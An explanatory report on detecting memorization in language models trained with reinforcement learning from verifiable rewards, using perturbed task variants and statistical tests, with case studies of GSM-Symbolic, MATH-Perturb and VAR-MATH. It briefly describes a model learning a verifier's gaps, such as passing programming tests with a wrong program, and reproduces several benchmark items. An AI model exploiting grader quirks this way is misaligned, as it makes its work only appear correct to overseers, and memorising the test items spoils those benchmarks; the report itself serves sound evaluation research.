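# Detecting memorized solutions in reinforcement-learning-trained models with perturbed task variants

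## How a model can learn its training tasks instead of a general skill

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model attempts a task, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes right attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR to turn a general text-producing model into one that reasons at length before it answers.

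Checkable tasks are limited in number, so a training run often repeats them. If a model's score on algebra problems rises during such a run, the model may have become better at algebra, or it may have learned those particular problems or the quirks of the program that grades them. The score would rise in each case. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by changing the tasks slightly and checking whether the model still succeeds, and by measuring how much its answers vary between attempts.

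### The training loop

A reinforcement-learning run draws its tasks from a finite set called the task pool. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each training step takes 32 questions from the pool, and the model writes 16 rollouts for each question. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning and the final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a probability distribution. A verifier then scores each rollout. For mathematics, it compares the final answer, which must be in a fixed format such as a box, with a stored answer. For programming, it runs the code on test cases. Apart from a check on formatting, the reasoning before the answer doesn't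 affect the score.

To turn scores into learning, the training procedure compares each rollout with the others in its group. The usual rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper replacement for methods that train a second model just to estimate how well an average attempt would do. GRPO takes the group's own average instead. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

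Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimizer then adjusts the model so that the tokens of the correct rollouts become a little more likely and those of the wrong ones a little less.

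If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem in that step. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong scores the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the attempts are right. Using a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, they estimated that 44% of groups of eight attempts are all right or all wrong.

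The model never sees the stored answer in this loop. RLVR can only strengthen what the model has already written in one of its own attempts, so memorization under RLVR has to start with an attempt that reaches the right answer by chance. A model that learns by imitation can instead copy a solution it could not have produced.

An epoch is one pass through the pool. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 epochs, so it was trained on most questions once or twice. Smaller pools are repeated far more often. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 epochs on the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch, for a total of 160 attempts at every problem. In this report, pool overfitting means improvement on the tasks in the pool that does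 not carry over to new tasks of the same kind.

### What repetition can teach

Ideally, training teaches a model a general method. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports something close to this for probability questions about causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. RLVR corrected errors specific to that domain and strengthened a systematic technique, summing over the variables that a question leaves open. The models needed some initial success, and training helped less when the questions were too hard for them at the outset.

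Repeated training on a task can also teach a model one specific answer to it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2048, about 12.699, but the stored answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before training, 57.8% of the model's attempts ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% in 12.8. Training accuracy still approached 100% within a hundred steps, so the model had learned to give the stored answer instead of the more accurate one. Training accuracy also converged when Wang and colleagues changed the stored answer to 4, a worse answer that the untrained model sometimes gave. It did not converge when they used 929725, presumably because the model never produced that number and so never earned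 a reward.

Oddly, the same training raised accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Some of that rise probably came from better answer formatting, which Wang and colleagues found was also a large part of the gain from full pools. Late in the run, the model's text on the sail problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and mostly right. A model that has memorized a task may therefore have learned other things too.

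A model can also learn a method that works for the wrong reasons or in too few cases, which falls between a general method and a stored answer. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on two puzzles, rewarding only the final number. One puzzle asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, and the final number is its length, 3. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave little more than a number. Its majority answer over 256 attempts was right more often than before, even for list lengths not seen in training, but the model seldom identified the entries in the subsequence.

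Alam and Rastogi also predicted the model's answers from features of the list, such as its length and how often neighbouring entries rise. These features predicted the answers well after training (an R² of 0.74, where 1 is perfect) but not at all before. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because some of the features come from patience sorting, a correct algorithm for this puzzle, and would also have predicted a perfect solver's answers. The missing reasoning and missing subsequences are stronger evidence.

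The same kind of reward worked better on the other puzzle, which asks for the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. The majority answer named exactly the right activities in about 34% of tests, up from 0.4%. Final-answer accuracy improved on both puzzles, so telling the two results apart required examining the rest of the output. Fresh tasks would not have exposed the subsequence shortcut either, because it was a narrow method that carried over to new lists, not overfitting to the training pool.

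A model can also learn a regularity of the verifier. If a set of programming tests never includes a negative input, for instance, the model can learn this and earn full marks with a wrong program. Some recall predates the RLVR run. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that one model, given only the first 80% of each problem's text, answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly but 0.0% of the newer AIME 2025 competition. They take this as a sign of contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data.

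### The variant test

A variant is a changed version of a task for which the tester knows the correct answer. If a model has a general method, it should cope with any change that the method covers. If it has stored an answer, a change that makes the answer wrong should trip it up. The perturbation gap puts a number on this:

perturbation gap = accuracy on the original tasks − accuracy on their variants

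A model that solves 80% of the originals and 65% of the variants has a gap of 15 percentage points.

A short word problem might read, "Maya packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each. She gives away 5 candles. How many candles does she have left?" The answer is 6 × 8 − 5 = 43.

| Change | The task now reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Maya has 6 boxes, and each one holds 8 candles. After she hands 5 candles to friends, how many remain? | 43 |
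| Reordered | Maya gives away 5 candles. Before that she had packed 6 boxes with 8 candles each. How many candles does she have left? | 43 |
| Renamed | Tomas packs 6 crates with 8 lamps each. He gives away 5 lamps. How many lamps does he have left? | 43 |
| Renumbered | Maya packs 7 boxes with 9 candles each. She gives away 4 candles. How many candles does she have left? | 59 |
| Changed so that the old method fails | Maya packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each. She gives away 5 boxes. How many candles does she have left? | 8 |

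Lower scores on the reworded or renamed task suggest that the model uses the exact phrasing as a cue to a stored answer. Reordering can reveal that a model relies on the order of the numbers instead. A model that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third gets the original task right but answers 22 on the reordered one. Good results on these variants are only weak evidence of skill, because the correct answer is still 43 and a model that remembers the gist of the problem and its answer will pass.

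Changing the numbers closes that loophole. A drop in accuracy then suggests stored answers, and a model that keeps writing the original answer, 43, is strong evidence of them. Renumbering cannot detect a fixed recipe such as "multiply, then subtract", which works for any numbers and fails only when the problem gives away boxes instead of candles. A drop on that variant suggests a narrow method, but the recipe's wrong answer is again 43, which could equally come from memory. Making both changes at once separates the two explanations by their wrong answers, which can be more informative than the error rate. With 7 boxes of 9 candles and 4 boxes given away, memory gives 43, the recipe gives 59, and the correct answer is 27.

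Apart from memorization, the main explanation for a model scoring lower on a variant than on the original task is that the variant is harder. If the original task is to multiply 6 by 8, multiplying 7 by 9 is about as easy, but multiplying 67 by 89 is not, and a generator that draws numbers at random will produce many problems of the harder kind. Rewording a task can also make it ambiguous, and changing its structure may add steps.

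In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) show how far a model's accuracy can drop when tasks get harder. They gave a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and asked for inputs that produce it. They trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on others, so memorized answers were no help. On tests as hard as the training tasks, the model scored about 90% and worked backwards through the function in 85% of its responses. On harder tests, it often abandoned this method and guessed whole strings one after another, in many cases until it ran out of space. It worked backwards in less than half of its responses on three of the four harder test sets. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest set, where the input and output differ in length.

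The first model failed to generalize to those tests, but it was not reciting memorized solutions. Someone who treated the tests as variants would have measured a gap of more than 80 points and might well have called it memorization. Pang and Wang then trained a second model on a mix where half the tasks had exactly one solution. On the harder tests, it used the backwards method almost twice as often as the first model and scored much better. Its accuracy on the easier tests was about the same.

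A partial remedy is to measure the accuracy gap between the original tasks and their variants before training as well as after. If the gap grows from 5 points to 15, the variants' initial difficulty explains only 5 of those points. Difficulty may still explain some of the growth, because accuracy can improve less on harder tasks. In Pang and Wang's experiment, accuracy on the easier tasks climbed from a low start to about 90%, while accuracy on the hardest set ended at 6%, so it cannot have risen by more than six points. The gap between the two therefore grew during training. Variants that match the original tasks in difficulty are a better safeguard, but they are harder to make.

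### Measuring how varied the answers are

Writing variants takes work, and each variant needs a reliable answer. Rollouts are another source of evidence, because a model that has converged on one way of answering a task will write much the same thing every time.

A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a task that the model solves with probability p per attempt. A model that solves every task half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of 0.996. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@8 is still 0.5. Comparing pass@k at small and large k thus shows whether extra attempts solve more tasks.

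Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token within a single rollout. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all possible tokens. When only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use entropy for membership detection, which means judging from a model's behavior whether a given task was in its training data. They caution that RLVR can also lower entropy on tasks outside the training data, so low entropy alone is weak evidence that the model trained on a task.

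The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random trained-on task above a random new one. Suppose a detector gives two trained-on tasks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two new tasks scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It correctly ranks three of the four pairs that contain one trained-on task and one new task, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

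## Renumbered school problems: GSM-Symbolic and its statistical critics

The best-known variant test changes the names and numbers in school word problems. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. GSM8K became so popular that its test questions have probably leaked into many models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers.

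One question is about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template gives each number a range and requires the parts to sum to the total. One version has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 90. A typical condition in other templates is that a division leaves no remainder.

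Mirzadeh and colleagues filled each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of questions with one version of every template in each, or 5,000 questions in total. They reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight solved examples.

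### What each change did

Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, although scores still varied from set to set. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and made scores vary more, and changing both lowered the average further. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
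|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The added clauses make a question take more steps to solve. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the price to $18. Most models did much worse on these longer questions, but that is weak evidence of memorization, because the questions are harder for anyone. Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause. The model became slightly better at questions with one added clause and worse at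 questions with two.

The most famous part of the study is GSM-NoOp, a dataset that adds a statement to each question that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the original questions to 18% on GSM-NoOp. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement mostly didn't help.

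Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They suggested contamination as one explanation for the models' lower scores on renumbered questions. Critics objected to both the statistical analysis and the question variants.

### How large a drop chance can produce

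A model's accuracy on 100 questions is only an estimate of its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84% to 96%. If the same model scores 86% on another 100 questions, the second set may happen to contain more questions that it finds hard. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for drops of more than about 8 points.

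In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov applied this reasoning to the published scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found the variation between sets striking. For Phi-3.5-mini, the lowest and highest of the 50 scores were about 15 points apart. But the scores of a model that is right 82% of the time should vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3.8 points on sets of 100 questions, and the measured figure was 3.4. The wider spread on harder questions doesn't need a special explanation either, because chance variation depends on p(1 − p), which grows as accuracy falls towards 50%.

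Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's score changed significantly on the renumbered questions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse than on the originals (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are doubtful because the original table gives them exactly the same scores on the renumbered questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying mistake.

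The other 21 models showed no significant difference, but most still scored lower on the variants. To test the overall trend, Ivanova and colleagues picked seven models, one from each family, since related models tend to make similar mistakes. The drop was barely significant for the largest models (p = 0.047) and not quite significant for the smallest (p = 0.078). This suggests a real but modest average drop that a test of any single model is too weak to confirm.

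Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. Phi-3.5-mini's average over the 50 variant sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so by that test its drop of 5.9 points is more than 10 standard errors. But its original score of 88% is based on just 100 questions and has a standard error of 3.2 points. When that uncertainty is included, the drop is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

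In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that chance should play little part in the results. They argued that someone who truly understands a question will solve it whatever names it uses, so a model that solves the original but fails a renamed copy doesn't understand it. They accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Their argument is somewhat persuasive as a point about reasoning, but it doesn't help detect memorization, because a model that makes random errors on one question in ten can also solve an original and fail its renamed copy without having memorized anything.

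The useful comparison for detecting memorization is between the original questions and other versions of them. If a model handles the originals no differently from the variants, its original score should fall within the spread of its scores on the 50 variant sets. GPT-4o's original score is almost exactly at the average of its variant scores. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is suggestive, and Phi-2's is 3.3 above, which is hard to attribute to chance.

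### Comparing each question with its own variant

Treating the two scores as separate samples wastes information, because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original questions and 85 of their variants, one variant per question. As separate samples, the gap of 5 points has a standard error of 4.7 points. Now match each question with its variant. Let b be the number of pairs where the model solves only the original, and c the number where it solves only the variant. The standard error of the gap is then

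SE = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n]

If b is 7 and c is 2, the standard error is 3.0 points. The other 91 pairs have the same result in both versions, so they contribute nothing to the gap and add little to its standard error. If success on a variant were unrelated to success on its original, about 22 pairs would have different results, and pairing would not reduce the standard error.

The formula can still mislead when few pairs differ. With b = 5 and c = 0, it gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which makes a 5-point gap look significant. But if each difference were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such formulas usually greatly understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

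Averaging over repeated attempts also makes smaller differences between models detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 when each model's results are also averaged over many attempts. Adding variants of the same question helps less than adding the same number of new questions, because 50 versions of one template are not 50 independent questions. In Miller's example of a school mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, the standard error was 0.9 points when every translation counted as a separate question, but 1.6 points after allowing for the grouping.

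### Testing 20 models again

Ivanova and colleagues couldn't pair the questions, because they had only the total scores. Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open models again and kept the result for every question. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), they fitted the following model to each language model's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a renumbered one. The term u is a random effect, a separate adjustment for each template that accounts for how hard that question is for the language model. β₁ is then the effect of renumbering, measured between versions of the same question. This serves the same purpose as pairing, but it can handle one original and 50 variants. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison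 on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that, for two sets of scores, a linear model with random effects for questions gives the same result as Miller's paired formula.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. A quicker approximation had found ten, but it was unreliable on this data. Testing 20 models at the 5% level should produce about one false positive even if no model has a real drop. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant. The new run also supports the suspicion about the original table, since Gemma-7b lost only 0.3 points instead of the apparent 24.4, and Llama3-8b's apparent gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6.

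Długosz and colleagues call the effect "strikingly less prevalent" than the original study implied. That is fair as a count of significant results, but 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. With only 100 original questions, even a drop of 6.7 points (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) didn't reach significance. There probably was a general drop, although these tests can't show which of the models without significant results had it, or what caused it.

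### The variants had larger numbers

A general drop could come from harder arithmetic rather than memorization. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the published template for the toy question can't produce the original question. It requires a total between 100 and 500, where the original has 62, and between 85 and 200 balls, where the original has 14. They measured how often two models make addition mistakes and used this to estimate the effect of the larger numbers. Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference would account for most of that model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference is only 0.8 points. The estimate comes from a single template, which may not be typical.

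Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the original questions with those in the variants and found a clear shift towards larger numbers. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below that point is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. In one example from their data, a variant of the toy question replaces 31, 8 and 9 toys with 71, 47 and 30, which are harder to add. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added them up to 158 instead of 148, subtracted the given total of 238, got −80, and declared that the question contained an error.

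Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem. They found more three-digit answers in the variants, but argued that models such as Gemma2-9B can handle numbers of that size. The instruction-tuned version of that model got 98.9% of calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps. If a question takes four calculations, the model would get all of them right 95.7% of the time on the originals and 93.4% on the variants. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for about two percentage points of a drop in accuracy, even in a model that is good at arithmetic.

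To separate the two effects in the eight language models with a significant drop, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of the size of the numbers in each question to their statistical model. Four of the eight made more errors on questions with larger numbers. After this adjustment, the drop was no longer significant in four models, including three of those that made more errors with larger numbers.

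A drop can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of solving a variant were 0.33 times its odds of solving the original before the correction for number size and 0.59 times afterwards, so number size explains a good part of its drop. For Gemma-2b, the ratio only rose from 0.42 to 0.49, which moved the p-value from just under 0.05 to just over it. Number size explains little of Gemma-2b's drop, even though the model is one of the four.

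### Why particular models failed

Długosz and colleagues also tried to find out what went wrong in each of the eight models by changing the format of the eight solved examples in the prompt. Two new formats used ordinary language, one plain and the other starting with a list of the given quantities and the quantity to find. Two others used short Python programs, so the model only had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic.

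Phi-2's drop persisted in both ordinary-language formats but disappeared when the model wrote programs. With the plainer program format, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. This points to weak arithmetic, so the clearest drop in the study probably did not come from memorized answers. Gemma-2b's drop remained in the plain format but disappeared when the examples listed the quantities first. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of which number belongs to which object.

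Llama-3-8B had a different problem. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% and 16% in the two new ordinary-language formats, and it often gave no answer. The researchers suspect that it struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem.

Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B seemed to rely on patterns from their training data. Their drop was significant only in the original format, which closely follows a widely used GSM8K prompt, and large numbers didn't explain it. But this difference in significance is weak evidence. With the plain format, Gemma-2-9b still lost 5.5 points on the variants, compared with 7.9 in the original format, and a change that small could easily be chance. Its loss shrank to 0.8 points when the examples listed the quantities, which is stronger evidence. Długosz and colleagues present all of these explanations as hypotheses that someone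 would have to check by looking inside the models.

### Were the irrelevant clauses really irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions, so sampling error can't explain the results. The results are still open to doubt because the questions themselves may be ambiguous. A reader told that five kiwis were smaller than average may reasonably wonder whether to count them.

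A re-test in March 2026 tested this on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the testers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses meant to be irrelevant, which produced 945 usable questions. On the full set, the models' accuracy dropped much as it had in 2024. The testers then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected clause gave last month's sale price for an item, leaving two prices to choose from. One accepted clause offered a discount for buying more items than the customer wanted. On the 117 accepted questions, the drop was at most 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

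Most of the apparent failure in these models therefore came from questions that a careful person might also have read differently. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the judgment of what counts as ambiguous was unreliable. When Claude Opus judged the same clauses, it accepted 36% instead of 12%, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero on its selection too. The filter may also have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones, which would make the remaining test easier. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every mistake in the 2024 results. For example, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices it was given for some school supplies when a question asked for the cost now but mentioned that they had been 10% cheaper last year.

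Newer models can still lose accuracy when the content of a school problem changes more deeply. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the objects in a problem and the relations between them but keeps the calculation, the answer and roughly the difficulty the same. Across 14 recent models, the average drop rate was about 28% at the strictest setting, and drops were larger when the rewriting was combined with changes such as those in GSM-Symbolic. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation because human reviewers validated the published questions. Stored answers are not a good explanation either, because a model that recalled the original answer would still be correct. The drop is better evidence that these models depend on familiar wording or situations.

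## Renumbered competition problems and models trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers usually evaluate RLVR in mathematics on problems harder than those in GSM8K, often from competitions for American high school students. Such a problem may have a trick that makes it easy, and a model that has memorized the trick will still solve it when only the numbers change.

Srivastava and colleagues published Functional MATH in early 2024, some months before GSM-Symbolic. It consists of similar templates for problems from the MATH collection. The models they tested, of which GPT-4 was the best, lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy on the new versions. (An 80% loss would take a model from 50% correct to 10%.) In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 18 mostly newer models on their own edits of MATH problems. Only one model lost more than 15% of its accuracy on edits that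 left the original method working.

### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

Huang and colleagues started from 279 problems at MATH's highest difficulty level, 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each. The simple version keeps the solution method and usually changes only the numbers. The hard version changes the text about as little, but the original method no longer works. Every new version has a different answer from the original, so a memorized answer is always wrong. The table gives results for six of the models, in percent.

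| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, but the students had made these problems harder on purpose, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or choosing numbers too large for trial and error.

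The simple versions are more informative, because Huang and colleagues report separate scores for problems from MATH's training and test sets. MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 original training problems but only 12 of their simple versions. On the 115 test problems, it solved 6 originals and 9 simple versions. The same people made the same kind of edit to both groups, so the drop on the training problems is unlikely to be due to harder variants. MetaMath-13B had very probably memorized many of the training problems.

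Across all 18 models, accuracy on the simple versions was 4.2 points lower than on the originals for training problems and 0.1 points lower for test problems. Without MetaMath-13B, the differences are 3.0 and 0.3 points. The accuracy of DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, from the project that introduced GRPO, fell from 42.7% on the original training problems to 35.4% on their simple versions, and rose from 29.6% to 30.4% for the test problems. These scores can't show whether the model learned the training problems during reinforcement learning or before.

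### Old solutions to new problems

Huang and colleagues also read the models' wrong answers to the hard versions. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked out that all three must sit together, but ignored the order and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

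Another original asks for all integers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard version changes the denominators from 4 and 2 to 9 and 3 and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only the smallest. Memory of the original wording would explain this, but so would a general habit of listing every solution.

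Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors per model and estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The models rarely recited the original answer or solution. For 15 of the 18 models, the original problem's answer made up less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions, and a model essentially repeated its response to the original in only one case. Most of what Huang and colleagues call memorization is using a familiar method without checking that it still applies.

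Such a mistake doesn't prove that the model trained on the original problem, because a similar problem in the prompt can evidently mislead a model too. When Huang and colleagues put the original and its solution into the prompt, nearly all models improved on the simple version. On the hard version, the example corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5%.

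### VAR-MATH: five versions of each problem

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) applied the template method to models trained by reinforcement learning. It used three tests popular in RLVR research: AMC23, with 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME24 and AIME25, each with 30 problems from a harder competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

In one AMC23 problem, two cities are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from city A at 18 miles per hour and Beth from city B at 12, and they meet 27 miles from A. The template gives Alicia a speed X between 10 and 20 and Beth a speed of 30 − X, so their speeds always add up to 30 and the answer is 45X/30. Another problem asks for x + y when y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y², with x and y positive. In place of the 4, the template allows only 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36, whose square roots are whole numbers. Restrictions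 like these keep the variants about as hard as the originals, which the GSM-Symbolic templates did not always do.

Yao and colleagues found templates for 37 of the AMC23 problems, 24 of the AIME24 problems and 25 of the AIME25 problems, and derived the answer formulas by hand. Each template produces up to five variants, so the 24 AIME24 templates can supply at most 120 questions. The AIME24 variant test has 126, so the six problems without a template apparently stayed in it unchanged.

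The models answer every variant several times. To score a problem, Yao and colleagues pick one answer per variant at random and calculate two scores:

loose = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

strict = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K

Here K is the number of variants, and c_k is 1 if the model answers variant k correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The loose score is the share of variants the model solves. The strict score is 1 only if it solves all of them. Yao and colleagues repeat the random choice many times and average the results. They recommend the strict score as the main measure because, they argue, a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever the numbers are.

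### Why strict scores fall without memorization

Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves each version of a problem, including the original, with probability p. Its score on the original and its loose score are both p, but its strict score over five variants is p⁵.

| Chance of solving any one version | Expected strict score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 34% |
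| 80% | 33% | 59% |
| 50% | 3% | 94% |

The relative drop is 1 − p⁴, so it is largest for weak models and hard tests. Yao and colleagues compare the strict score with ordinary accuracy on the original problems, which requires only one correct answer per problem. It would be fairer to pose each original problem five times and require all five answers to be correct.

Real problems differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect. A model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest has loose and strict scores of 80%. A model that always solves four versions of every problem and never solves the fifth also has a loose score of 80%, but its strict score is zero. Only this last pattern would suggest that the model depends on particular numbers. Finding it requires the success rate on each variant, because the two summary scores alone can't distinguish it from unreliability.

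### Did reinforcement learning cause the drops?

The table shows AMC23 results, in percent, for the smaller models and one much stronger model. The last column divides the strict score by the loose one to show how much of a model's average accuracy remains when consistency is required.

| Model | Original | Loose | Strict | Strict ÷ loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (before RL) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
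| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 | 49.9 | 28.9 | 0.58 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 | 52.2 | 33.6 | 0.64 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 0.68 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 0.79 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 0.72 |
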